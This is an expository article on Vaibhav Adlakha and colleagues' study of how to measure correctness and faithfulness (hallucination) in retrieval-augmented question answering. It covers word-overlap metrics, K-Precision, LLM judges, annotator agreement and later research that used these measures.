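# Vaibhav Adlakha's work and the measurement of hallucination in retrieval-augmented generation

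## The study and what it set out to measure

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step called the retriever looks through a collection such as Wikipedia for passages that seem relevant to a question, and a language model then writes an answer from the question and the passages. Chatbots that search the web work this way, as do systems that answer questions about a company's documents. The method lets a model use information that was not in its training data, and it gives the reader a source to check the answer against.

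Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of about 100 words. One neural network turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its content, and another did the same for the question. The retriever picked the chunks whose vectors had the largest inner product with the question's vector. A text-generating model called BART then produced the answer. In the variant that relies on one chunk for a whole answer, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

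$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, z),$$

where $z$ runs over the $k$ best chunks, $p_\eta(z \mid x)$ is the weight that the retriever puts on a chunk, and $p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability that the generator writes $y$ with that chunk in view. Training adjusted the question encoder and the generator together. An instruction-following model, one trained to carry out requests in plain language, can do without this joint training: a developer simply pastes the passages into the prompt.

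Neither arrangement forces the model to use the passages, and it can also draw on parametric knowledge, meaning whatever it retained from training. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved document contained the answer. A system that can only copy from the documents would have scored zero on them. They counted this as an advantage, and it is one for a user who only wants the right answer. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the documents, but others probably came from memory, and a reader can't tell which from a correct answer alone.

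Fluent answers are harder to score. Older question-answering systems, trained on a single dataset, tended to return a name or a date, which a program could compare with a reference answer. An instruction-following model writes sentences and often adds information that the user didn't request. That information may be true or false, and may come from the retrieved passage or from what the model learned in training. Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues set out to score such answers in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2024), which they first posted in July 2023.

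### Correct, faithful, true

The study opens with the question of where the pop group One Direction is from. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, answered London, which the supplied passage supports. It also added Mullingar, the Irish town that one of the members comes from, which is correct but not in the passage.

The answer is correct, because it gives the user what the question asked for. Correctness in this sense is a matter of the user's information need, and the study judges it against a reference answer. The answer is only partly faithful. Faithfulness requires that everything in the answer be stated in the supplied passages or follow from them, and half of this answer fails that test. Whether a statement is true is a separate matter again, since passages can be wrong and models can know things that the passages leave out. All four combinations of support and truth occur:

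| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the passage** | London, in the One Direction answer | A former office-holder's name, taken from an outdated passage |
| **Not supported by the passage** | Mullingar, in the same answer | "1835" as the year in which graphite replaced lead in pencils |

The pencil answer also comes from the study, in which Flan-T5, a Google model, gave the date even though its passage explained that pencils never contained lead. The outdated passage could come from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which would support the name of whoever held an office that year, long after someone else had taken over.

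Hallucination here covers the whole bottom row, so the Mullingar example counts even though it is true. Many people use the word only for false statements, and the choice of definition changes what an evaluation measures. When Lewis and colleagues had people compare 452 pairs of generated quiz questions, they defined a statement as factual if trusted external sources could corroborate it. Raters found the RAG system's output more factual in 42.7% of pairs and plain BART's in 7.1%. The Mullingar example would meet that standard but not a standard of faithfulness to the source. Faithfulness is the standard that matters to someone who wants to know what a particular contract contains, even if the contract is mistaken.

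An answer can also be faithful and true without being correct. If GPT-3.5 had copied a different fact about the band from the passage, its answer would have been fully supported, but the user still would not know where the band was from. When the passages do not contain the answer, the best response is to decline. The study tests this separately by supplying irrelevant passages.

### Adlakha's other work

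Vaibhav Adlakha is a doctoral researcher in natural language processing at McGill University and Mila, the Quebec AI institute, supervised by Siva Reddy. Adlakha's CV gives the research aim as better text representations for RAG, which concerns the retriever. The question-answering study, written with Parishad BehnamGhader, Xing Han Lu, Nicholas Meade and Reddy, examines the generator. Adlakha, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2022) had earlier introduced a dataset of conversations that move between subjects in *TopiOCQA*. In *LLM2Vec*, BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024) later converted text-generating models into encoders, which turn text into vectors for search. A text generator normally processes each word using only the words before it. They let the model use the whole text when processing each word, trained it briefly to fill in masked words, and then trained it to give similar vectors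 to two slightly perturbed readings of the same sentence. In *LLM2Vec-Gen*, BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2026) made the vector represent the model's likely response to a query instead of the query itself. This raised the average score on a standard benchmark for text vectors by up to 8.8% over the LLM2Vec model used as teacher.

### Models, questions and passages

The study compares four instruction-following models: Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters, Stanford's Alpaca with 7 billion, GPT-3.5, and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama-2. All four are old now, and their scores matter less than how the team obtained them. The team used Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), a question-answering model fine-tuned for each dataset, as a baseline. The comparison is imperfect because Flan-T5's general training had already included two of the three datasets.

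Those two are Natural Questions, which consists of queries that people typed into Google, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. A HotpotQA question might ask which of two documentaries deals with fiscal issues, with one passage on each film. The third dataset, TopiOCQA, holds 3,920 conversations, which on average contain 13 questions and answers and draw on four Wikipedia documents. According to *A Survey of the State-of-the-Art in Conversational Question Answering Systems* (2025), the person asking saw only titles and section headings, while the person answering could read the full documents. The questions are therefore closer to those of someone who does not yet know the answer. They also depend on earlier parts of the conversation. For example, "she" in the sixth question may refer to a person named in the second. Researchers still use the dataset to test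 search, for instance in *CompCQR* (2026), which compares turns that change the topic with turns that stay on it.

The models received different passages in each test. To test correctness, the team gave them passages from a real retriever, eight per question in Natural Questions and HotpotQA and four in TopiOCQA, where the conversation so far takes up room in the prompt. FiD could take many more, up to 100 on Natural Questions. To test faithfulness, the team supplied the gold passage, which the dataset marks as containing the answer. Natural Questions had no ready-made gold passage in this setup, so the team searched with the question and reference answer together and used the top result. To test refusal, the team supplied a passage that did not help answer the question.

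Using gold passages separates the generator's failures from the retriever's. If a model is given the right passage and still adds information that isn't in it, the retriever did not cause the error. The team acknowledged that this setup is less realistic than ordinary use, where a prompt contains a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages.

### What the annotators decided

The human labels are the part of the study that has held up best. For correctness, the annotators judged 1,200 answers, 100 from each of the four models on each of the three datasets. They saw the question or conversation, the reference answer and the response, but not the model's name. Two of the study's authors labelled each answer, and a third person settled disagreements. They marked 961 answers (80%) correct and 239 incorrect. The sample included only questions for which the retrieved passages contained the gold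 passage, so the 80% success rate applies only to cases where retrieval succeeded.

The two annotators agreed on 92.42% of the answers. That overstates their consistency, because people who mark most answers correct will often agree by luck. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With four fifths of the answers correct, two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree about $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time. A kappa of zero would mean that the annotators agreed no more often than chance. The published kappa is 76.4%, so their agreement was roughly three quarters of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

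To measure faithfulness, annotators judged 600 answers, 50 for each combination of model and dataset. They first checked whether the passage was relevant to the question, since a "gold" passage found by search can be the wrong one. Removing the answers with irrelevant passages left 544. In the 2023 version, which covered fewer models, 11 of the 15 questions removed this way came from Natural Questions, where the team had found the gold passages by search. The annotators then marked how much of each remaining answer the passage supported. It supported all of the answer in 85.3% of cases, part of it in 9% and none of it in 5.7%. The team counts these labels as 1, 0.5 and 0 when averaging them.

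Agreement on faithfulness was lower, at 86.33%, with a kappa of 70.57%. Annotators can disagree about partial support, for example over whether a rounded number follows from the passage. The calculation that reproduces the kappa for correctness gives a value closer to 48% when applied to the final faithfulness labels, so the published figure may be based on a wider set of judgements, perhaps including those about relevance. The faithfulness labels are best treated as good but somewhat less reliable than the correctness labels.

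The team used both sets to test automatic scoring, which was done either by counting shared words or by asking another language model to judge. To see how closely each automatic measure follows the annotators, they computed rank correlations, which compare the order of the scores and ignore their size. Spearman's coefficient replaces each score with its rank and measures how closely the two rankings match. Kendall's is based on how often both scorings put the same answer ahead when answers are compared in pairs. Both coefficients are 1 for identical orderings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones; the study reports them multiplied by 100. A measure can correlate well with the annotators even if it scores every answer far too low, provided that it ranks the better answers above the worse ones.

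Because the human labels have only two values, some measures cannot correlate perfectly with them. A measure that gives every answer a different score ranks some correct answers above others, while the labels treat them all as equal. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, the highest Spearman coefficient such a measure can reach is $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$, or about 0.69 for the study's correctness labels. A judge that outputs only yes or no can reach 1. Real word-overlap scores contain many ties, which raises their maximum, but a yes-or-no judge's small lead over a graded score may still partly reflect this limit. For faithfulness, only about 80 of the 544 answers were not fully supported, so the correlations depend heavily on how a measure scores those 80.

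### How the claims changed

In the abstract of the first version, which Mila's *Vaibhav Adlakha* page still reproduces, Adlakha and colleagues described instruction-following models as competitive on correctness and added that these models "sometimes even outperform fine-tuned models". In the published abstract, they wrote that the models "perform comparably". The earlier wording was based on recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response. GPT-3.5 had scored above FiD on this measure on all three datasets. But recall does not penalise a long answer for extra content, so it is a weak basis for ranking one model above another, and the published wording is the one to cite.

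The description of the models' weakness changed too. In the 2023 version of the abstract, they "struggle to stick to the provided knowledge", whereas in the 2024 version they struggle to judge whether that knowledge is relevant. Both versions add that they "often hallucinate in their responses".

That phrase seems strong given that the passage fully supported 85.3% of the labelled answers, but one answer in seven with some unsupported content may well count as "often" for a system that people consult for facts. The 85.3% also combines results from models that behaved differently. In the 2023 labels, average faithfulness ranged from about 80 out of 100 for Alpaca on TopiOCQA to 100 for Flan-T5 on HotpotQA, and Flan-T5 tended to write short answers, which leave little room for additions. More importantly, the team used gold passages and removed the cases in which the passage turned out to be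 irrelevant. The figure therefore covers only cases where the models had the right text, and the rate of unsupported answers after a failed search could be very different.

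## Scoring answers by the words they share with a reference or a passage

The study's three test sets contain 13,529 questions in total. Four models produced more than 54,000 answers to them, too many to label by hand, so the team needed an automatic score. The simplest kind counts the words an answer shares with another text, which is the reference answer when measuring correctness and the supplied passage when measuring faithfulness.

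### Comparing the answer with a reference

A program first normalises both texts. The usual convention comes from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset of 2016, and researchers still follow it, for instance in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026). The program puts everything in lower case, deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and closes up extra spaces. What remains is a list of tokens. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the two normalised texts are identical and 0 otherwise. The other measures give partial credit. If $A$ stands for the answer's tokens, $R$ for the reference's, and $|A \cap R|$ for the number they share, then

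$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,|A \cap R|}{|A| + |R|}.$$

For the One Direction question, the reference is "London, England", and GPT-3.5's answer begins "One Direction are from London, England". EM is 0 because the texts differ. Two of the answer's six tokens are in the reference, so precision is 2/6. Both of the reference's tokens are in the answer, so recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5. When the answer goes on to mention Mullingar, F1 falls to 0.36 but recall stays at 1.

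F1 depends heavily on answer length. If an answer contains the whole reference, F1 equals $2|R|/(|A|+|R|)$, so with a two-token reference, a good answer scores below 0.3 once it reaches twelve tokens. References in Natural Questions average 2.16 words, so one ordinary sentence is long enough to bring the score that low. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's average F1 on questions about long personal conversations rose from 18.7% to 52.9% when the researchers changed only the prompt. The prompt that asked for terse answers scored highest.

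F1 also depends on which words are counted. The same researchers give "The country is Sweden" an F1 of 0.40 against the reference "Sweden", which is right if "the" counts as a token. The SQuAD convention ignores "the", so the score would be 0.50. F1 scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable, even for the same answers.

### How the scores compare with human judgement

Adlakha and colleagues published the average score that each measure gave to the 961 answers that people had marked correct and to the 239 they had marked incorrect. Weighting the two averages by those counts gives the overall score that each measure would report for the sample:

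| Measure | Average on correct answers | Average on incorrect answers | Implied average on all 1,200 | Spearman correlation with people (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.22 | 0.00 | 18% | 27.3 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 38% | 47.3 |
| Recall | 0.85 | 0.23 | 73% | 60.0 |

EM scored more than four in five answers as wrong, although the annotators accepted 80% of them. Almost all of its errors were rejections of correct answers, since it accepted only one of the 239 wrong ones. Recall comes much closer to the human total, but partly because its errors offset each other. It gives correct answers less than full credit and wrong answers an average of 0.23, more than twice what F1 gives them.

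The team contradicts itself about F1. With 0.5 as the pass mark, they report that F1 accepts 39% of the correct answers, and later that it wrongly rejects 39% of them. The first figure must be right, because the median F1 of the correct answers is 0.33, which means at least half of them fail, and 448 of the 961 (47%) score 0.3 or less. F1 therefore rejects about 61% of the correct answers.

For the failure analysis, the team sorted those 448 answers by the reason for the low score. In 60.81% of cases, the answer was more elaborate than the reference. One question asked for the theatre where the composer of the musical *Big Fish* is a resident artist, and the reference was "Ars Nova Theater". Alpaca named the theatre in a full sentence that repeated the question and added the composer's name and the city. Its answer had 20 tokens after normalisation and scored 0.26 on F1 and 1 on recall.

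Open-ended questions were the next largest group, at 10.81%, and recall helps little with them. When asked what the Watergate scandal was, Flan-T5 called it a political scandal involving the Nixon administration that led to Nixon's resignation. The reference described clandestine and often illegal activities by members of that administration. Both are good answers, but Flan-T5's contains only 4 of the reference's 15 tokens, and two of those are "was" and "of".

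The remaining failures were more varied. Some answers used a numeral where the reference had a word, or gave a full date where it had only a year. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one about who won a coaching award, with no year given. Natural Questions often lists the members of a set as separate references, "Vermont" in one and "Maine" in another, so a model that names them all in one answer matches none of them exactly. In TopiOCQA, by contrast, a model named one or two songs where the reference listed five or six, and the annotators accepted the answer.

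Recall tracks human judgement best among the word-counting measures, which makes sense because most of the failures came from extra words. A stricter version, which requires the whole reference to appear as an unbroken string, did worse, at 52.5. More surprisingly, measures built to recognise meaning also did worse than recall. BERTScore compares words using vectors from a language model called BERT, so synonyms can match, but its F1 version reached only 31.9. It still compares the whole answer with the whole reference, so extra content lowers the score. BEM, a BERT model trained to decide whether two answers are equivalent, reached 53.7. Only judges made by prompting GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than recall. (The EM figure looks slightly too high, since the published counts imply a correlation of about 23, but EM's rank stays the same.) These correlations use the study's own labels, not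 the later relabelling in *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ispas and colleagues, 2025).

### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

On Natural Questions, the fine-tuned FiD has an EM of 46.57 and GPT-3.5 has 1.41, but GPT-3.5 has the higher recall, 57.98 to FiD's 54.45. Llama-2 has the lowest EM of all the models (0.64) and the highest recall (59.28). Fine-tuning taught FiD to write answers in the style of the references, and EM largely measures that style.

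The lead is smaller than the published text suggests, because the text reports relative differences. The team writes that GPT-3.5 outperforms FiD by 6.48% on Natural Questions, which is 3.53 points divided by 54.45. The leads of 10.27% on HotpotQA and 9.33% on TopiOCQA amount to 6.2 and 5.8 points.

Even that lead may come partly from longer answers, which recall doesn't penalise. The annotators didn't label any of FiD's answers, so nobody knows how much. FiD was by far the smaller model, with 220 million parameters, although it was given more passages.

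Later researchers have found that recall can be misleading when references are long or loosely worded. *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) reports recall alongside a score from an LLM judge. Adding retrieved passages raised both on biomedical questions. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters rose in recall from 0.19 to 0.21, but its judge's score fell from 0.54 to 0.50. An 8-billion-parameter model also rose in recall and fell in the judge's score. *All for law and law for all* (2025), on answering legal questions, dropped a related measure, ROUGE recall, which also counts shared word sequences. ROUGE recall kept falling as the researchers supplied more passages, while an automatic judge's scores for faithfulness and relevance rose or held steady. The researchers attributed this to answers that reworded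 the reference.

### Comparing the answer with the passage

Comparing a response with a reference answer doesn't show whether additional information in the response came from the passage. The long-standing measure for this was Knowledge-F1 (K-F1), which uses the F1 formula with the passage in place of the reference. It suits tasks in which the response should restate the passage. In question answering, however, the response should normally use only a small part of the passage, and K-F1 penalizes it for leaving out the rest.

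Suppose a passage has 100 tokens. A two-token answer copied from it has a K-F1 of $4/102$, or 0.04. A rambling answer of 50 tokens, ten of which have no basis in the passage, has a K-F1 of $80/150$, or 0.53. The score rises with length, and longer answers are more likely to include unsupported additions. This probably explains why K-F1's correlation with the human faithfulness labels was negative, at −10.3.

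The team's alternative drops the half of the formula that causes this. If $K$ is the list of tokens in the passage,

$$\text{K-Precision} = \frac{|A \cap K|}{|A|}.$$

In the invented case, the short answer now scores 1 and the rambling one 0.8. The annotators counted an answer as faithful only if the passage supported all of it, and K-Precision's correlation with their judgments was 49.8. Leaving the question's own words out of the count lowered the correlation to 43.6. Two purpose-built detectors did much worse. FaithCritic, a model trained to spot hallucinations in dialogue, reached 11.3. Q², which generates questions from the answer and checks whether the passage yields the same replies, reached about 29. GPT-4 as a judge did somewhat better than K-Precision, at 55.0.

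A correlation of 49.8 is moderate, though these yes-or-no labels cap any score without ties at about 61.

What K-Precision can't do is understand a sentence. The following example is constructed for illustration and does not come from the study. Take the passage "Ottawa is the capital city of Canada" and two possible answers:

| Answer | Relation to the passage | Tokens found in the passage | K-Precision |
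|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa is not the capital of Canada | Contradicts it | 5 of 6 (all but "not") | 0.83 |
| Canada's capital is Ottawa | Follows from it | 3 of 4 (all but "canadas") | 0.75 |

The count follows the SQuAD convention, which drops "the" and turns "Canada's" into "canadas", which doesn't match "canada". Splitting off the possessive would give the second answer a score of 4/5, still lower than the contradiction's.

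### Why K-Precision is not a hallucination rate

With gold passages from Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 scored 65.5, meaning that on average about a third of the tokens in its answers did not appear in the passage. Those tokens were not necessarily hallucinated, since a model may use a synonym, change a verb's ending or add a linking word. By comparison, the lowest average in the 2023 human labels was about 80.

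The score also depends on how much text the model receives. When the team replaced the single gold passage with eight retrieved ones, GPT-3.5's K-Precision on Natural Questions rose to 81.5. The retrieved passages included the gold one for only 36.79% of the questions, so better evidence is an unlikely cause. The score plausibly rose because eight passages contain more words for an answer to match, though the model also wrote different answers in the two tests. On HotpotQA the score hardly changed, from 81.4 to 80.6, so the size of the effect can't be assumed. Refusals also tend to score low, because "I don't know" shares few words with most passages. K-Precision is safest for comparing models given the same passages and instructions.

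Even then, K-Precision favours models that write little. Flan-T5 had the highest score on all three datasets, and a model that copies one name from the passage gets full marks. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, found the same weakness in more sophisticated measures that split an answer into claims and check each one. Santillana used data from 157 races for which the complete set of relevant facts was known. Grok-4.3 was the most precise of the leading models tested, with 89% of its claims supported, but it covered only 46% of the relevant facts and came last once the score took coverage into account.

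Adlakha and colleagues acknowledged that both of their measures are easy to game. For example, recall may give a statement and its negation the same score. They reply that question-answering models usually respond with affirmative statements. That is reasonable for the models they tested, but it depends on how those models usually answer, so it would offer no protection if a developer trained a model to maximise recall.

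K-Precision gives a perfect score to a model that copies out everything in its prompt. The team replies that such a model would do badly when given an irrelevant passage, because it would copy that too instead of declining. This reply works only for an evaluation that includes irrelevant passages. Recall would not expose the copying, since a gold passage normally contains the reference answer's words, so a model that recited the passage would score close to 1 on both measures.

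### What later users of the measures found

In *MTRAG*, a benchmark of conversations with a retrieval system, IBM's Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) cite the study for a score that combines BERT-based recall against the reference, BERT-based K-Precision against the passages, and ROUGE-L, which rewards words that appear in the same order as in the reference. They report that the BERT-based K-Precision correlates well with human ratings of faithfulness, whereas the closest equivalent in the original study scored only 23.1, less than half the figure for plain word matching. Both results may be sound, because the reference answers in *MTRAG* average 97 words, compared with two or three in Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and people rated faithfulness on a four-point scale. The difference suggests that a measure needs checking again when the kind of answer changes.

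The combined score also exaggerates differences in quality. Human raters gave the reference answers 3.8 out of 4 overall and GPT-4o's answers 3.6, but the combined scores were 0.87 and 0.46. Much of this gap reflects wording, because two of the score's three parts compare an answer with the reference, and the reference matches itself.

IBM kept using the score for newer models. Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) applied it to 666 further tasks in *MTRAG-UN*, and it made up a third of the official result in a 2026 competition with 26 teams. The winners, Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues (2026), tested seven models separately before combining them, as described in *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8*. Qwen3-235B had the best score from the LLM judges, 0.85, but came fifth on the word-based part with 0.53. GLM-4.6 scored 0.77 with the judges and 0.63 on the word-based part.

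Rewording probably accounts for many such disagreements. *Highlight & Summarize* (Cherubin and Paverd, 2025), from Microsoft, compared an ordinary RAG system with one that first extracts relevant text and then has a second model write an answer from the extracts alone. It used RepliQA, whose documents describe fictitious people and events, so parametric knowledge was of little use. The best version of the new system scored 0.69 on K-Precision and 0.64 on recall, against 0.76 and 0.78 for ordinary RAG. An LLM judge nevertheless marked 95% of its answers correct, against 94% for ordinary RAG. On a set of biomedical questions, the gap in K-Precision was wider, at 0.35 against 0.55, while recall was 0.44 for both systems and the judge again rated the new one slightly higher, at 89% against 86%.

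Cherubin and Paverd conclude that K-Precision rewards verbatim copying. The case is strong for recall on RepliQA, because recall and the judge both measured correctness against the same reference. It is weaker for K-Precision, because the judge did not check whether the passage supported every part of an answer, so equally correct answers could still differ in faithfulness.

Word matching can also overstate how many answers are correct. In *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning*, Basu (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer 83 questions about patients' records, using several methods to select which parts of the record to show it. The overlap measure counted an answer as correct if it contained at least half of the expected tokens. With one selection method, it counted eight answers (9.6%) as correct, while an LLM judge counted one (1.2%). For example, when asked whether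 a patient took the drug lisinopril, the model replied that the medication section mentioned it. The reply contains the drug's name but doesn't answer the question.

With Basu's own selection method, overlap erred in the other direction, crediting 8.4% where the judge credited 25.3%. Which method came out ahead therefore depended on the measure. The numbers are small, and no clinician checked the answers, so the case for preferring the judge's ranking depends on how reliable the judge is.

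## Using a language model to judge the answers

Another way to score an answer is to have a language model judge it. Unlike word counting, a language model can distinguish "is" from "is not". Adlakha and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. McGill-NLP, the research group behind the study, published the two prompts on the project's page.

To judge correctness, the model receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and must reply yes or no. To pass, the response must contain everything in the reference, including numbers and dates. It may add other information but must not contain contradictory statements. If the response offers an answer only as a possibility, the model should treat it as definite. To judge faithfulness, the model receives the passage in place of the reference, and must reply no if the response contains any specific detail that the passage neither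 states nor implies. A model that follows these instructions should pass the One Direction answer on correctness, because the answer names London, and fail it on faithfulness, because the passage doesn't mention Mullingar.

The correctness prompt is stricter than the annotators, who accepted some answers that gave only part of a list in the reference. A judge that follows the prompt has to reject those answers. The prompt also works poorly for open-ended questions, where a good answer may leave out half of what the reference mentions. The team found that these questions were the most common source of GPT-4's errors.

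GPT-4's verdicts had a Spearman correlation with the human labels of 67.5 for correctness and 55.0 for faithfulness. GPT-3.5 reached 61.4 and 23.9, which is slightly better than recall on correctness but less than half of K-Precision's correlation on faithfulness. One likely reason faithfulness is harder to judge is that it requires noticing that something is missing from a long text, rather than comparing two short ones.

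Although GPT-4 did best on both, the team scored its 54,000 answers by word overlap, because a commercial model was expensive to use on that scale and other researchers had found systematic biases in LLM judges. The biases remain a problem, but cost is mostly no longer one. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, paid about $11 to generate 1,500 answers with GPT-4o-mini and score each on four measures. At that price, 54,000 answers would cost about $400. The strongest judges can still be too expensive for a large study, as *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) reports of Claude Opus 5.

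### Correcting for the judge's errors

GPT-4 accepted 89% of the answers that people had marked correct and 13% of those they had marked incorrect. It matched the final human label about 89% of the time, not far below the 92% agreement between two annotators. But of the 1,200 answers, it wrongly rejected about 106 and wrongly accepted only about 31, so it accepted 74% overall, while people accepted 80%.

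If the two error rates are known, the total can be corrected. Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct answers, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and $f$ the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. The judge's overall acceptance rate is then

$$p = t\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p - f}{t - f}.$$

For GPT-4, this gives $(0.739 - 0.13)/(0.89 - 0.13) = 0.80$. That result was guaranteed, because both error rates come from the same 1,200 answers. The formula is useful for new answers. If GPT-4 accepted 85% of a new batch, the formula would estimate that 95% were correct. The raw score is too low when more than about 54% of the answers are correct, and too high below that. It also shrinks differences between models, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 7.6.

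In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction, which comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and has long been familiar in epidemiology. They add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in $t$ and $f$ as well as in $p$. In one of their examples, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, so it would give a score of 30% to a model that got nothing right. At that raw score, narrowing the interval to ten points takes about 200 answers labelled by people, no matter how many other answers the judge scores.

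The correction works only if $t$ and $f$ are the same on the new data, though the share of correct answers may differ. The study measured these rates on answers from four models released in 2022 and 2023, using questions for which the search had found the right passage. The rates probably don't apply to long reports from a current model, and certainly not to a different judge.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyses a further risk that arises when comparing models. Suppose two models are both right 80% of the time, but one writes more persuasively, so GPT-4 accepts 23% of its wrong answers instead of 13%. The raw scores would be 76% for the more persuasive model and 74% for the other. Applying the same correction to both gives 83% and 80%, which widens the gap even though the models are equally accurate. A weaker judge makes the divisor $t - f$ smaller, which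 increases this error. A team that compares models therefore needs some human labels for each of them.

### Errors in the labels, and scoring claim by claim

Error rates also depend on the human labels being right. In *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ispas and colleagues reviewed all 400 of the study's correctness labels for Natural Questions and found mistakes. Some of the most common were answers marked correct that shared nothing with the reference. They corrected the labels and dropped one question that was too unclear for even a person to answer, which removed four responses and left 396.

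The corrections made little difference to the study's conclusions about recall. On this subset, recall's correlation with the human labels rose from 55.02 to 56.89. Ispas and colleagues worked only with Natural Questions, so the labels for the other two datasets have not been checked in the same way.

They used the corrected labels to test smaller judges with openly available weights, which an organisation can run on its own machines without sending confidential documents to a supplier. Their judge works in three steps. It first splits the answer and the reference into simple statements. "Albert Einstein was born in Barcelona Spain, 1879" becomes three: one each for the country, the city and the year. It then labels each statement according to whether the other text supports it. Finally, a program collects the labels and calculates a score. For correctness, this is a form of recall that counts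 statements instead of words. For faithfulness, the judge checks the answer's statements against the passage:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{statements that follow from the passage}}{\text{all statements in the answer}}.$$

RAGAS, an evaluation tool by Es and colleagues, had already used this approach to faithfulness. Scoring each statement separately shows which one failed, while a single yes-or-no score doesn't. The two kinds of score aren't interchangeable. An answer with nine supported statements and one unsupported statement scores 0.9 when each statement is scored separately, but fails the yes-or-no test. If each statement in a ten-statement answer independently had a 95% chance of being supported, only about 60% of answers would be fully supported. The same system could therefore be reported as having a 5% or a 40% hallucination rate.

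On correctness, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma2 reached a correlation of 62.06 and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama3 reached 63.59, averaged over five runs. Both did better than recall, and the gap between them is smaller than the variation between runs. The 8-billion-parameter Llama models did worse than recall, with 44.41 at best. These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 67.5, which was calculated on all three datasets with the uncorrected labels.

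The results also depended heavily on how the program collected the labels. The best scores came from a search pattern that tolerated stray characters between the word "verdict" and the label. Llama3 70B's correlation fell to 49.44 with a stricter pattern, and to 40.52 when the researchers had the model copy its verdicts into a fixed format. Choosing the best of the three methods on the same answers used for the final score makes that score somewhat optimistic.

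For faithfulness, Ispas and colleagues used WikiEval, a set of 50 questions that GPT-3.5 had answered once with a passage and once without. Two people had chosen the more faithful answer in each pair. K-Precision matched their choice 96% of the time, and the published figure for RAGAS was 95%. Llama3 70B scored between 94% and 96%, depending on how ties are counted. Each of the 50 pairs is worth two percentage points, so these differences are too small to rank the methods.

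Choosing between two answers is easier than judging one, especially when the model wrote one of them without seeing the passage. Faithful answers usually scored above 0.5 on K-Precision, but many unfaithful ones got middling scores too, because they were on the same subject and used many of the same words. No threshold would separate the two groups cleanly. Gemma2 and Llama3 70B separated them better, almost always giving faithful answers a score of 1 and rarely giving it to unfaithful ones.

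### Scores with the same name can measure different things

DeepEval, the tool that Bal and Puhan used, also splits answers into claims, but it counts a claim against the answer only if the claim contradicts the passages. When the researchers withheld the passages, the answers scored 0.978 for faithfulness because there was nothing to contradict. Answers written with passages scored lower, between 0.893 and 0.902.

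Bal and Puhan recognise this as an artefact and advise reading faithfulness together with relevance, on which the answers without passages scored only 0.287. Their other results have the same problem. A tool that looks for contradictions would accept the Mullingar statement, so a score of 0.90 doesn't mean that the passages supported 90% of the claims. Bal and Puhan suggest that their instruction to use only the passages kept hallucination low, which may be true, but this measure can't show it. They also list as a limitation that GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers.

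A faithfulness score can also correlate poorly with human ratings because the raters were judging something other than faithfulness. *KoBLEX* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings of answers about Korean law. A generic faithfulness score had a correlation of only 6.87 (out of 100), against 61.25 for token F1 and 84.90 for a judge designed for the task. But the raters had to consider whether an answer addressed the question, interpreted the law accurately and applied all the relevant provisions. The tailored judge was given the expected answer as well as the provisions, and its instructions closely matched the raters' instructions. An answer that accurately restates one provision and overlooks another is faithful but legally wrong, so a good measure of faithfulness could do badly in this comparison. The result supports giving a judge a detailed prompt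 more strongly than it counts against measuring faithfulness.

According to the *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025), the organisers of the 2025 LiveRAG challenge scored correctness from −1 to 2, a range borrowed from an earlier challenge called CRAG, and scored faithfulness separately from −1 to 1. *TopClustRAG at SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (2025) explains that the correctness score combined how much of the reference's vital information the answer covered with how directly it addressed the question. In the first session, teams from Hefei University and the University of Ioannina both scored 0.69 for correctness, but Hefei scored −0.91 for faithfulness and Ioannina scored 0.46.

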